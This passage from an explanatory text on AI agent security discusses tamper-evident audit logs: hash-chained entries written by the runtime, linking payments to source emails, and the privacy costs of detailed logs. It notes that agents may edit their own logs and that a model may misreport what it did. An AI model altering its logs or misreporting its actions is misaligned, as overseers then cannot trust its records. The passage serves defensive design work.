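To repair the damage, a company has to know what the agent did. Saltzer and Schroeder called one version of this idea compromise recording. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get the papers out only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will find out. If the papers contain a battle plan, the owner can make a new one. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that this would work well on computers, because a break-in usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the record of it.

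The same problem affects agents that can edit their own logs. Of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, only Nanobot protected its log files from tampering. OpenClaw had a security audit that searched installed code for a dangerous function, but it detected only one way of writing the call.

Only the runtime should write the log, because it receives the actual tool calls, whereas the model may misreport what it did. To make later changes visible, each entry can include a fingerprint computed from the entry before it:

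hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, and H is a function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result. If someone changes an old entry, all the later fingerprints stop matching. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute them, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to another machine.

The log also has to connect actions with their causes. The double payment to Bob appears in the bank's records as two ordinary transfers with different references. If the company's log stores the invoice number and source email with every payment, the duplicate is easy to find. When an email turns out to be forged, the accountant can also list every payment that depended on it. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) similarly records which steps depend on each other, and does so automatically, so when one fails, it can roll back or replan the affected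 steps without restarting the whole task.

Such a detailed log is a risk because it collects bank details and private messages in one place. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend recording selectively and controlling who can read the log. But if the company leaves out too much, the accountant may not know which payments to recall.
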